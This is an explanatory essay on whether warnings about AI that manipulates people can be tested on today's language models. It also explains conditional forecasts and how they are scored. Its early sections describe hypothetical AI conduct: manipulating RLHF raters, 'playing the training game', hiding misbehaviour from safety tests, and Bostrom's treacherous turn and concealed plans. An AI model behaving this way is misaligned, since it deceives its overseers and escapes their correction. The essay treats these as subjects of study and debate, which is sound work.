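# Whether predictions about superhuman manipulators can be tested on current language models

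## What the warnings said and which systems they were about

A superhuman manipulator is a hypothetical AI system that can change people's beliefs or choices, against their interests and without their noticing, better than any human could. Between 2014 and 2022, several writers on AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, warned that developers might build one without meaning to. They described two ways this could happen. A system could learn enough about people to work out how to mislead them, or developers could train it on people's approval, so that misleading the people judging it became one way to score well. The warnings were about what could happen if AI systems became more capable than any that existed at the time.

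Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, fit both descriptions. They learn from a huge amount of human writing, and their developers refine them with human ratings. People disagree about whether the behaviour of these models so far bears on the warnings. Advocates say the warnings stand, while skeptics say either that the evidence so far counts against them or that nobody could ever have tested them. The dispute is partly about what the original authors predicted and for which systems.

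### How human judgement enters the training of a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next word. Developers start with a network that produces gibberish. They show it a passage, compare its prediction with the actual next word, and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over a large part of the text on the internet.

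This stage rewards a model for predicting text that people wrote, and so for predicting people, but not for influencing them. Ajeya Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, argued that a model cannot reach high accuracy across many genres at once using crude statistics of language, so the pressure for accuracy pushes it to learn deeper regularities, including "intuitive psychology". A system's human model is whatever it has learned that lets it predict how people think, judge or react. Researchers disagree about how rich the human models of language models are. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, cite some evidence that language models infer the hidden states of the people who wrote their training text, and note that other researchers contest it. They also point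 out that novels and web pages are full of people manipulating one another, which a model can learn to imitate.

Developers then turn the predictor into an assistant. They usually train it first to imitate good answers that people have written. Next they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters, the people whose judgements developers use to train or evaluate the model, score its outputs or pick the better of two. The developers use these judgements to train a second network, the reward model, to predict what a rater would prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs get high predicted ratings.

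The ratings record what a person thought of an answer after a limited time examining it. In Cotra's description of this training, a model gets positive reward when evaluators believe it answered truthfully, and business advice earns reward partly for sounding promising. Some rewards don't depend on opinion, such as a game score or whether code compiles. Where opinion is the only check, raters may approve more answers than are correct, and the difference between the approval rate and the correctness rate is the approval–correctness gap. Carroll and colleagues relay an early suspicion about this gap, that language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong, possibly because authoritative language fooled their raters. This was a conjecture in 2023, and experiments on misled raters came later.

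### Manipulation, persuasion and error

Carroll and colleagues offer incentive, intent, covertness and harm as properties from which one can build a definition of manipulation by machines. They do not claim to settle the definition, and philosophers have not agreed on one even for manipulation between humans.

A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour raises the reward the system receives in training. One can find incentives by drawing a graph of causes and effects, with nodes for the system's decisions, the things those decisions affect, and the reward. If a path runs from a decision to the reward through some variable, the system has an incentive to control that variable. In a graph for RLHF, the path would run from the answer to the rater's opinion of it, and then to the reward. Honest, useful answers are rewarded through the same path, so the graph shows that the system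 has an incentive to influence the rater's opinion, but not whether informing or misleading the rater is the easier way to do it.

Carroll and colleagues define a system as intending a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about consciousness. One possible test is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts its behaviour to preserve its influence over the person, but when Carroll and colleagues wrote, researchers had not agreed on how to measure intent. They stress that a system does not necessarily act on an incentive, since too little data, training or capacity can each prevent it from doing so.

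Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them, and it is mainly what distinguishes manipulation from related forms of influence. Influence that a person knows about is persuasion if they assent to it and coercion if they don't. Deception is a special case of manipulation in which the deceiver intends to produce a false belief. Manipulation can also rely entirely on true statements, as when someone describes recent, real plane crashes to keep a friend off a flight.

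Harm is the hardest of the four to assess because it requires a comparison with how the person would otherwise have fared. People regularly change their minds without a machine's influence, often for the better, and someone has to decide which changes count as harm.

Rater manipulation is behaviour, learned or chosen, that wins a rater's approval by distorting the rater's judgement instead of doing the task well. It does not require a plan. For example, a model manipulates raters if ratings have repeatedly favoured a confident tone that stops raters from checking, and the model has come to use that tone whenever its answer is weak. A model that gives a wrong answer because it lacks the knowledge has made an error, even if a tired rater approves the answer. Both cases widen the approval–correctness gap, so an observer cannot distinguish them by the size of the gap alone.

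### Why approval would stop being good evidence

The most careful early argument about human models was *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar, a research scientist at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for theoretical work on AI safety. Kumar and Garrabrant imagine engineers using an artificial general intelligence (AGI) to design a city's mass transit system. The engineers run the AGI in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, on made-up city data. Its designs look sensible and come with supporting arguments and metrics, and the engineers must decide whether to build one.

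The answer, they argue, depends on whether the system models humans. They distinguish what people would want on reflection from the procedures that stand in for it, such as approval or what looks good in the time available. A system that models humans knows about these procedures, so its output will be partly good transit design and partly what people tend to approve of. Where the two differ, the engineers can't detect the difference by inspecting the design, because their inspection is itself an act of human approval. The paper calls this a loss of independent audits. In information-theoretic terms, the system's outputs share more information with the auditing process than they would if the system knew nothing about auditors.

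Suppose that a system with no model of humans produces 100 designs, of which 30 are good and look good, 10 are bad but look good, and 60 are visibly bad. An auditor who passes the 40 good-looking designs is right about three quarters of them. Now suppose that a second system produces the same 30 good designs but uses knowledge of auditors to make 60 of its bad ones look good. The same auditor passes 90 designs and is right about only a third of them. Kumar and Garrabrant themselves say that people should expect to be fooled to the extent that a bad design that looks good is easier to produce than a good one. There is therefore less reason to worry if good designs are easy to produce.

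Avoiding human models does not remove the problem. Engineers who reject a flawed design, debug the system and try again gradually select for designs that get past them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker than pressure from the system's own optimisation, because it acts only when somebody redesigns the system, while the optimisation acts constantly. They compare a student who learns the material with one who studies past tests. The higher the second student's marks, the less reliably they indicate knowledge. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it.

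Their other argument is about accidents. Engineers may implement a design incorrectly, so they would want every system near the intended design to be safe too. A good psychological model makes it much easier for a system to hide its activity from people or manipulate them, because the system can infer what mistakes its overseers will make and which loopholes they will miss. This is the reasoning behind their most quoted sentence, "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." The sentence means that little would have to go wrong for a system with a good human model to use it in this way, not that such a system will.

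They concluded from this only that designers should do human modelling very well or not at all, and should therefore choose early, a view highlighted in MIRI's *February 2019 Newsletter* (2019). They acknowledged that a system with no human model would be hard to use well, and that even abstract puzzles reveal information about the people who set them. Garrabrant later discussed the matter with Rohin Shah of DeepMind, in a conversation published by Bensinger (2021) as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. The main counterargument was that people who oversee a system's reasoning give it a reason to learn about them, so a ban on human models would also rule out a promising kind of oversight.

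Kumar and Garrabrant's 2019 argument covered language models only by implication. They thought an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world was much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. The industry later built its most capable systems by training them on human text.

### What training on ratings would reward

Unlike Kumar and Garrabrant, who worried about what a system knows, Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, worried about what human feedback would teach it. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, he wrote, "Human operators are fallible, breakable, and manipulable." Raters make mistakes that are regular enough to predict, so a system that learns to predict their ratings perfectly will also learn to predict their mistakes. If the system then searches hard for whatever scores highest, some of the outputs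 it finds will be ones that cause human error. Yudkowsky added that no reward generated by humans can reliably record how good an action was, since a system can also obtain a high reward by deceiving or replacing the humans who generate it.

Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, told the story in more detail and kept it closer to existing practice. In her version, an imaginary company called Magma trains a single model, Alex, by prediction, then by imitation, then by reinforcement learning on human feedback across many difficult tasks. By the end, Alex can advance frontier science on its own and has what she calls situational awareness, meaning it understands that it is a machine learning model, how its training works, and how the people who reward it think. She compares Alex to an English student who knows exactly how the professor's politics affect the marking.

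Alex then gets more reward by doing what she calls playing the training game, which means making its behaviour look as desirable as possible and knowingly disregarding its trainers' intentions where they conflict with that. In her examples, a model trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s would get more reward for hiding heliocentrism than for reporting it. A model could also make itself seem kinder or more hardworking than it is, much as a barista gets bigger tips by acting more charming. Or it could improve the results that evaluators notice while making rare disasters, to which they give too little weight, more likely.

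Cotra considered better raters as a remedy. More thoughtful raters would remove many errors, but Alex would then gain by manipulating them, sometimes in ways they were not self-aware enough to punish. Training against bad behaviour once trainers discover it has the same limitation, because Alex would get the most reward by misbehaving in ways they could not detect. Cotra expected such measures to make Alex safe and honest in day-to-day situations, as far as researchers could tell, and she did not think that flattering evaluators in the laboratory would do much damage by itself. She worried about how the underlying strategy would carry over once many copies of Alex were running research that humans could no longer follow.

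Some people had argued to her that training might favour straightforward honesty, as an especially simple or natural strategy, even if manipulation earned slightly more. She found their arguments uncompelling and thought it brittle to rely on gradient descent, the training procedure described above, failing to find the strategy that earned more. This disagreement is central to the subject. She explains in a footnote that by "incentivized" she means only that Alex would be rewarded more for the behaviour, and she treats whether training would find it as a separate question.

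### Why good behaviour might not last

An older argument explains why reassuring evidence might be weak. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagined a world in which automated systems grow safer as they grow smarter, so everyone concludes that smarter AI is safer. Researchers test a promising general system in a sandbox, find it cooperative, and let it out. The system then makes what Bostrom called the treacherous turn. An AI behaves cooperatively while it is weak, and increasingly so as it improves, but once it is strong enough it begins to pursue its own values without warning.

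Bostrom also imagines an AI that becomes dangerous without having a hidden plan from the start. Its final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only in roughly the intended way, by giving helpful answers and making money, and it serves the sponsor better as it becomes more capable. Then it becomes intelligent enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve this more reliably. If others could still stop it, it might conceal the idea until they no longer could. Its goal stays the same throughout, but greater capability changes the best way to achieve it. Bostrom adds a stranger case, in which an AI malfunctions in some reassuring way so that the engineers who examine it will trust its successor too much.

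Yudkowsky wrote that many of the problems of superintelligence will not appear naturally in systems weak enough to be safe. His example was an AI that changes its outward behaviour to look better aligned and deceive its operators. If one guesses, knowing nothing else, that this problem falls in the middle of the order in which the problems appear, then about half of them would first appear after it. Researchers could try to provoke such problems early, in weaker systems, but he doubted that they could foresee all the dangerous ones or reproduce them in the right form. The gap between systems people can safely observe and systems that could defeat them is central to the case that current models cannot test the warnings.

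Cotra expected a similar ambiguity. If later models showed fewer unintended behaviours, that could equally mean that safety training had worked or that the models had learned to anticipate the tests. She thought both sides might cite the same observations for years.

### Four claims that can be true or false separately

These texts are easy to lump together as a single prediction that AI will manipulate people. They contain at least four claims.

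The capability claim is that AI systems will be able to manipulate people, including experts checking their work. The incentive claim is that training on human approval rewards manipulation. The propensity claim is that systems will manipulate people without being asked to. The concealment claim is that people will not notice the manipulation, or will notice too late to matter.

A system might be able to manipulate experts when instructed but never do so otherwise. Training might reward manipulation that a model is too weak to discover. A model might also try to mislead its raters so clumsily that they catch it every time, which would support the propensity claim and count against concealment for that model. But the claims are not fully independent. Carroll and colleagues observe that a system's incentive to change people depends on its power to change them, so a system with little influence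 may have little to gain from trying. A system optimised over many steps also has more room to shift someone gradually than one judged on a single reply. An absence of manipulation in weak models might therefore reflect an incentive that is still small.

The authors do not all make all four claims, and they make them with very different degrees of confidence.

| | Bostrom | Kumar and Garrabrant | Yudkowsky | Cotra |
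|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Implied: the AI can mislead its own engineers | Manipulation is much easier with a good human model; no claim that AI will outdo experts | Yes: people should expect to lose to methods they would not understand | Yes: follows from her premise of a model that can do frontier science |
| Incentive | Not about training on approval; the sponsor case is a close relative | Yes: optimisation towards approval instead of real preferences | Yes: deceiving operators is a route to high reward | Yes: the centre of the argument |
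| Propensity | Yes, in his scenario, once the AI is strong enough | A risk if something goes wrong, not a forecast | Yes, for a system that strongly optimises the reward | Yes: the default without specific countermeasures |
| Concealment | Yes, until resistance is useless | Partly: audits reveal less | Yes: a strategically aware system chooses what people see | Yes: the model passes every safety test its makers devise |
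| Level of capability | "Sufficiently strong"; no threshold stated | "AGI"; no threshold stated | A "dangerous" level, described by examples; no measurable threshold | Advances frontier science autonomously, with high situational awareness |
| Firmness | Told as something that could happen | Tentative: "not intended to be decisive" | Close to certain | More likely than not, given three assumptions; not confident even of that |

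Cotra's argument assumes that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that human feedback on diverse tasks is enough to produce a model like Alex, and that companies take only basic precautions against a takeover. She adopted the assumptions about racing and precautions to make the argument clear, without asserting that they were true. Her "more likely than not" refers to AI taking over from humanity, a larger event than a model misleading its raters. Finding that a model flatters its raters therefore provides evidence about one step in her argument, but very little about the probability of a takeover.

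Yudkowsky's examples of the dangerous level include a system that is smart enough to treat humans as manipulable machinery and has any two-way channel to them. As a threshold for the capability claim, this is close to circular, because we would learn that a system had crossed it by seeing it manipulate people. Bostrom's "sufficiently strong" has a similar defect, since the turn itself reveals that the AI was strong enough. Cotra's level is the only one of the four that an observer could hope to check before the predicted harm occurs, but situational awareness is a spectrum and she set no threshold on it. She judged that GPT-3, released in 2020, had little situational awareness overall, because it could say that it was a language model trained by OpenAI but could not consistently predict text describing its own architecture and training. Her training recipe, however, was already in use. She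 wrote that Alex differed from existing models mainly in the difficulty and diversity of its tasks, its data, and its scale and architecture, and that it required no fundamentally new training technique.

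## How to score a forecast whose condition has not been met

The warnings are mostly conditional forecasts. They predict what will happen if an AI system reaches some level of capability. Once a system reaches that level, people can check the forecast against its behaviour. Until then, it is unclear whether the forecaster deserves credit, blame or neither. The same difficulty arises when a doctor tells a patient what will happen if he stops taking his tablets, and he keeps taking them.

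### Bets that are off when the condition fails

In Paris in 1935, Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who understood probabilities through the bets a person would accept, proposed treating "if A, then B" like a bet that is called off if A does not happen. Suppose Ann bets Ben £10 that the home team will win if the match goes ahead. If rain stops the match, the bet is off and nobody pays. Similarly, de Finetti's "tri-event" is true if A and B both happen, false if A happens without B, and null if A does not happen (Égré, Rossi and Sprenger, 2019, *De Finettian Logics of Indicative Conditionals*). Baratgin, in *Discovering Early de Finetti Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals*, describes this as the first essential step in de Finetti's account of conditional probability.

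A forecast that B will happen if A does can be scored only if A happens. Someone who bet that strong AI systems would mislead their raters therefore neither wins nor loses the bet when a weak system misleads its raters or behaves well.

De Finetti's rule also seems to match how people ordinarily judge such statements. In an experiment that Égré and colleagues describe, people labelled conditional sentences "true", "false" or "neither", and their answers fitted his rule better than they fitted rival rules.

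A conditional forecast can be reasonable even if its condition has not been met, just as a bet can be a good one even if it is called off. Égré and colleagues measure how assertable a conditional "If A, then B" is by the probability that it is true, given that it is either true or false. This equals the probability of A and B together divided by the probability of A, which is the conditional probability P(B | A). Their example is "If Paul is in Paris, then Paul is in France." While Paul is in Berlin, the sentence is null, meaning neither true nor false, but its conditional probability is 1, so anyone can safely assert it. Similarly, a warning about AI can be reasonable before any system meets its condition, though it does not yet count as a correct prediction.

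Textbook logic instead reads "if A, then B" as a material conditional, which is false when A is true and B is false, and true in every other case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) illustrates the problem with this reading using the remark "If you touch that wire, you will get an electric shock." If nobody touches the wire, the remark is true on the material reading, whether or not the wire was live. But "If you touch that wire, you will not get an electric shock" is then true as well. Likewise, if no AI ever reaches the stated level, the warning that such an AI will manipulate people is true on this reading, and so is the reassurance that it will not.

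The material reading also distorts probabilities. In the encyclopedia's example, Sue has a 90% chance of not being offered a job, a 9% chance of getting an offer and accepting it, and a 1% chance of getting an offer and declining it. If she gets an offer, the probability that she declines is therefore 10%. But the material conditional "if Sue gets an offer, she will decline it" is true whenever she gets no offer, so its probability is 90% plus 1%, or 91%. Similarly, on the material reading, someone who was almost certain that AI would never reach the dangerous level would have to assign a high probability to the warnings.

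The material conditional still has defenders. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that a conditional with a false antecedent (the "if" part) is true but misleading to assert, because the speaker could have said something more informative. The encyclopedia's objection is that the problem concerns belief as well as speech. Someone can consistently expect the Republicans to lose an election and reject the idea that they would double income tax if they won. *In Defence of the Material Conditional* (2026) takes Grice's side in a broad sense, attributing the supposed faults to misapplication and misreading. Whoever is right about the word "if", a forecast that is true only because its condition was not met gives no information about the forecaster's judgement.

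The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed a way to judge a remark like "If you touch that wire, you will get a shock" when you never touch the wire. We imagine a situation in which you do touch it and everything else stays as close as possible to how it really is. The remark is true if you get a shock in that situation. Nobody can observe an imaginary situation, but whether you get a shock there depends largely on whether the real wire is live, which an electrician can test.

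### Penalties for a wrong probability

Forecasters usually give probabilities, so scoring a forecast requires a rule that turns a probability and an outcome into a number. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, lists the two most common rules. The Brier score is (y − p)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave to B, and y is 1 if B happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score, in its penalty form, is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened. A lower score is better under both rules.

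A conditional forecast gets a score only if its condition is met. Suppose a forecaster gives B a probability of 0.9 if A happens. When A happens, her Brier penalty is (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01, if B follows, and (0 − 0.9)², or 0.81, otherwise. The table compares her with someone who has no idea and someone who claims to be certain, and gives logarithmic penalties in brackets.

| Probability of B if A happens | A does not happen | A and B happen | A happens without B |
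|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No score | 0.25 (0.69) | 0.25 (0.69) |
| 0.9 | No score | 0.01 (0.11) | 0.81 (2.30) |
| 1 | No score | 0 (0) | 1 (infinite) |

Some papers, including *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), add the squared errors for both possible outcomes. This doubles the figures, so the penalty of 0.81 becomes 1.62, but the ranking of forecasters stays the same.

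Gneiting and Raftery call a scoring rule strictly proper if a forecaster can get the best expected score only by reporting her true belief. The Brier score has this property. If she believes the probability is q but reports p, she expects a penalty of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). She cannot change the second term, which reflects how uncertain the event is, but she can reduce the first to zero by reporting q.

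Penalizing a forecaster by the distance between her forecast and the outcome would reward exaggeration. If she believed an event had a probability of 0.7, she would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.3 for reporting 1. Forecasting tournaments therefore use proper scoring rules, under which she expects the best score when she reports her true belief. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), Good Judgement Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

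Metaculus also asks its users for conditional forecasts in pairs. In an example from its *introducing conditional pairs*, users thought Alphabet, Google's parent company, was 56% likely to decline in value if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached a 5% market share, and 44% likely if Bing did not. If Bing falls short and Alphabet declines anyway, Metaculus scores only the 44% forecast, regardless of how carefully users made the 56% one.

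A forecaster can improve her expected score by lying about an action if the lie stops anyone from taking it. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, distinguish forecasts that are correct for conditions people can observe from forecasts that are also correct for conditions that never occur. In an example they adapt from earlier work, a decision-maker chooses between two actions by picking the one with the higher forecast chance of success. The true chances are 50% for the first and 25% for the second. An honest forecaster leads the decision-maker to pick the first action and expects a Brier penalty of 0.25. If she falsely reports 20% for the first action, the decision-maker picks the second, and her expected penalty falls to about 0.19 because a 25% event is easier to predict than a 50% one. Her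 false forecast can't be checked against an outcome because the decision-maker never tries the first action.

Even an honest forecast can affect whether its own condition is met. Boeken and colleagues mention a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads governments to impose social distancing, which then prevents the cases. A forecaster can avoid refuting herself this way by predicting many cases without distancing and few with it. Cotra's forecast was also conditional, since it concerned companies that take only basic precautions. If her argument leads companies to take much stronger precautions, her condition is not met, and their success neither refutes her forecast nor proves it right.

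### Scoring the theory behind the forecast

People can learn about an untested conditional forecast by testing the theory it came from. Suppose an electrician thinks there is a 50% chance that a wire is live, and that touching it would give a shock 95% of the time if it is live and never if it is dead. She therefore forecasts a 47.5% chance of a shock if someone touches the wire. She then sees a lit lamp on the same circuit. She would expect this 90% of the time with a live wire and 10% with a dead one, since bulbs blow and some lamps have batteries.

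The odds form of Bayes' rule tells her how far to change her mind. For a hypothesis H and an observation E, it is

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)].

The left-hand side is the odds on H after the observation. The first bracket is the odds before it, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if H is true divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. The electrician started with odds of 1 to 1, and the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9. The odds that the wire is live are now 9 to 1, a probability of 90%, and her forecast of a shock rises to 85.5% even though nobody has touched the wire.

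Comparing two hypotheses by likelihood ratio is equivalent to comparing their logarithmic scores on the same observation. The live-wire hypothesis gave the lit lamp a probability of 0.9, so its logarithmic penalty is 0.11, while the penalty for the dead-wire hypothesis is 2.30. The difference, about 2.20, is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio, 9. Statisticians call ratios of this kind Bayes factors, and Gneiting and Raftery relate them to proper scoring rules in general.

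The same approach applies to the theory that training on approval rewards manipulation. The theory yields a forecast about very capable systems, but it may also yield predictions about how often today's models mislead their raters, and researchers can check those now.

Anyone scoring a forecast has to be careful about which part of a theory an observation supports. Suppose a theorist predicted both that AI would advance quickly and that advanced AI would manipulate people. Rapid progress is evidence for his combined view over a rival view on which progress is slow. It is not evidence for his view over that of someone who also predicted rapid progress but expected the resulting systems to be honest. Both gave rapid progress the same probability, so the likelihood ratio between their views is 1, and the observation does not help decide which of them is right about manipulation.

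### When an expected observation fails to appear

In *Absence of Evidence*, Downey counts an observation as evidence for a hypothesis if the observation is more likely under that hypothesis than under the alternative. Not seeing something is also an observation. Downey's example is that people have explored most of the world's land without seeing a unicorn, which is evidence that there are none.

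The general principle is called conservation of expected evidence. It follows from an identity in probability theory:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not-E) × P(not-E).

A person's present confidence in a hypothesis H is the average of what it would be after seeing evidence E and after not seeing it, weighted by how likely each result is. Because an average lies between the numbers that go into it, if seeing E would raise her confidence, not seeing E must lower it. Econlib, an economics site, quotes this argument from a blog post by Yudkowsky, and the argument also applies to his own warnings about AI.

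The two changes can differ in size. According to the wiki of the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, a small chance of strong evidence in one direction must balance a large chance of weak evidence in the other. Suppose someone gives H a probability of 50%, and E would occur 10% of the time if H were true and 1% of the time if it were false. Seeing E would raise her confidence to about 91%, while not seeing it would lower it only to about 48%. If E would instead occur 90% of the time if H were true, not seeing it would lower her confidence to about 9%.

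Nobody can consistently count both possible results of a test in favour of the same hypothesis. Friedrich Spee, a Jesuit priest in seventeenth-century Germany, heard the confessions of women accused of witchcraft and described this kind of reasoning. If a woman fled, her accusers took it as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, they said the devil had held her back.

An advocate who would treat rater manipulation in today's models as support for the warnings must also treat its absence as evidence against them. That evidence may be very weak, depending on how likely manipulation would be in models of this strength if the warnings were right. A skeptic who counts the absence of manipulation against the warnings must likewise accept its presence as support for them. Neither can fairly judge the strength of the evidence after seeing the result, which is a good reason to write the probabilities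 down beforehand.

### Conditions that can change afterwards

De Finetti thought that the terms of a bet should leave no room for disagreement about who has won. This applies to the condition as much as to the outcome. If Ann and Ben had bet on what would happen "if the weather is decent", they could argue about whether a drizzly afternoon counted, and the loser would have a reason to say the bet was off.

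"Sufficiently strong" is a condition of this sort. Suppose a more capable model appears and does not manipulate anyone. An advocate of the forecast can say the model was not strong enough, which would make the forecast void rather than wrong. If the threshold is circular, as Yudkowsky's nearly is, the conditional probability is 1 by definition and the forecast cannot be wrong.

Skeptics can similarly redefine the outcome after the forecast. When a model misleads a rater, they can say this wasn't really manipulation, perhaps because the model had no plan, even if nobody mentioned planning at the time of the forecast.

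A forecaster whose prediction applies only above some level of capability can define that level by a test that a third party could apply, such as a score on a particular set of tasks. She can also give a probability for each of several levels, instead of only for a distant one. Suppose an advocate gives manipulation a probability of 10% at a low level, 40% at a middle level and 90% at a high level, while a skeptic gives it 2% at all three. If a system reaches the low level and manipulates nobody, the likelihood ratio of the advocate's forecast to the skeptic's is 0.90 divided by 0.98, or about 0.92, which counts slightly against the advocate. The same result at the high level would give 0.10 divided by 0.98, or about 0.10, and count heavily against the advocate. Forecasts at several levels let observers begin keeping score early, and a defined test lets them notice if the forecaster later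 moves the threshold.

### Assumptions that absorb a failed prediction

Even a precise prediction can fail without refuting the theory it came from. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. To derive a prediction, a scientist also needs auxiliary assumptions, such as that the instruments work and that nothing else is interfering. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the failure doesn't show which.

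Blaming an auxiliary assumption for a failed prediction is sometimes right. In the nineteenth century, Uranus did not move as astronomers expected from Newton's theory of gravity. Some of them supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to where Urbain Le Verrier had calculated it would be. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet to explain why Mercury's orbit also disagreed with the theory. Nobody confirmed that planet, and in 1915 Einstein explained the orbit by replacing Newton's theory. Le Verrier's reasoning was much the same in both cases, and it was respectable both times because astronomers could look for the planet he proposed.

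Probability can help divide the blame for a failed prediction between the hypothesis and the assumptions behind the test. Suppose the electrician's lamp had been dark. By her original figures, the probability that the wire is live would fall from 50% to 10%. She might reply that the bulb has probably blown. If she had doubted the bulb from the start, she might have expected a lit lamp only 50% of the time with a live wire and 5% of the time with a dead one. The dark lamp would then have lowered the probability only to about 34%. Either set of figures could be reasonable, but she has to choose between them before she looks at the lamp. Afterwards, she can check whether the bulb has blown by changing it.

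Arguments about current language models depend heavily on extra assumptions. An advocate may assume that today's models are too weak to discover a manipulative strategy, and a skeptic may assume that researchers would have noticed one. Researchers can test the first assumption by asking models to mislead people, and the second by planting manipulation and seeing whether auditors find it.

### Two meanings of "falsifiable"

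Critics sometimes call the warnings unfalsifiable. In Karl Popper's sense, a theory is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. A claim can be falsifiable even when its denial is not. No finite number of honest systems would contradict the claim that some AI will one day manipulate its raters, because the next system might be different. The opposite claim, that no AI ever will, is falsifiable because a single case would refute it. One of the two claims must be true, so being unfalsifiable does not show that the first is false. Adding a deadline to the first claim would make it falsifiable.

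Popper's sense of falsification fits probabilities badly. The hypothesis that a coin lands heads 90% of the time does not strictly contradict any sequence of tosses. But if the coin lands heads ten times and tails ten times, that sequence is about 27,000 times more probable with a fair coin than with the biased one. This is enough reason to reject the hypothesis, even though the result was possible under it.

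People also call one theory "falsifiable" relative to another when the two give different probabilities to something observable. This relation is symmetrical. If the warnings and a reassuring rival theory both imply that today's models will behave well, then good behaviour has a likelihood ratio of 1 and supports the reassuring theory no more than it supports the warnings. Someone who says the warnings are untestable in this sense should therefore name the rival, because the warnings might be untestable against one theory and easy to test against another.

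A theory that fits almost any result is still at a disadvantage. Suppose one theory spreads its probability evenly over ten results, while a second gives 90% to one of them. If that result occurs, the likelihood ratio is 9 to 1 in favour of the second theory. Any other result would have counted heavily against the second theory, which is why scientists value specific predictions made in advance.

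All of this assumes that people agree on how probable each theory makes an observation, and often they do not. If one electrician thinks the lit lamp is on the same circuit as the wire and another thinks it is on a different one, the first becomes more confident that the wire is live and the second learns nothing about it, although both apply Bayes' rule correctly. Looking at more lamps would not help them until they had traced the wiring. Advocates and skeptics are in a similar position when they disagree about what the warnings implied for models much weaker than those described.

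## The case that current models cannot test the warnings

Today's chatbots are usually helpful and polite. Advocates who think this doesn't weaken the warnings generally argue that such models would behave well at this stage whether or not the warnings were right, so their good behaviour is almost no evidence either way (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). They give at least five separate reasons, some of which defend much less of the original warnings than others.

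### Investors who got their money back

*‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* (Yudkowsky, 2024) presents one of these reasons as a dialogue about a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. A spokesperson for Bernie Bankman's firm says that everyone who withdrew their money after two years got back 144% of what they had invested, a gain of 20% a year. The spokesperson concludes that new investors will do equally well, and accuses anyone who doubts this of trusting elaborate theories over observation.

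An epistemologist replies that nobody has observed the new investors getting their money, or the rule that future investors will profit if past ones did. The spokesperson needs a theory to predict the future from the past, just as the doubters do.

At least two theories predict Bankman's early payments. He may be investing wisely and returning the proceeds, or he may be paying withdrawals out of new deposits, because satisfied customers attract more deposits. Outsiders can't see whether he is honest, so "he is honest" is as much an inference from his behavior as "he is scheming".

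If honest managers and fraudsters are equally likely to pay their first investors, the payments don't change the odds of fraud. Bankman's record may even count against him, since the epistemologist remarks that reliable returns of 20% a year are extremely hard to earn. Suppose one honest manager in 50 could earn that for five years, while one fraudster in five could attract enough new deposits to fake it. The record would then be ten times as probable if Bankman were a fraudster as if he were honest.

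The spokesperson next asks whether the epistemologist is certain that the new investors will lose their money. The epistemologist is not certain, because the scheme might attract enough deposits to survive another two years. The spokesperson then triumphantly calls the suspicion unfalsifiable.

The epistemologist replies with the example of a coin that one person thinks is fair and another says always lands heads. A single toss could refute the second claim but not the first, yet this is no reason to assume that every coin is rigged. Each head doubles the odds that the coin always lands heads, so ten in a row multiply them by 1,024. Even so, if only one coin in a million always lands heads, the odds are still nearly 1,000 to 1 that this one is fair. A theory that is easy to refute is convenient to test, but how likely it is also depends on how likely it was before the test.

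Yudkowsky makes the same point with the example of someone running blindly towards a cliff. A bystander who can't judge the runner's speed can't predict whether he will be falling in five seconds. Nobody should believe the theory that he will fly, even though it makes a more definite prediction.

A scientist who has been listening still feels that simple extrapolation is more empirical. The epistemologist asks whether Bankman's returns would continue after a nuclear war. The scientist says no, so he has used a theory to decide where the pattern ends. He then suggests extrapolating only within the circumstances in which people have seen the payments. But the epistemologist can claim to respect the same limit, because a fraudster attracts money in one phase and takes it in another. Deciding which circumstances matter requires some idea of what produces the pattern. Yudkowsky concedes that plain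 extrapolation is right for the mass of an electron, since the electron has no known parts and there is nothing else relevant to know about it, but he denies that an AI model is like that.

Yudkowsky's dialogue refutes the view that a good record is enough by itself, but it is unclear how many people hold that view. One reviewer could find nobody who argued as the dialogue's spokesperson does. Another reader suggested Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) as an example. The reviewer replied that the three accept the need for hidden causes and argue that the evidence fits a benign one better.

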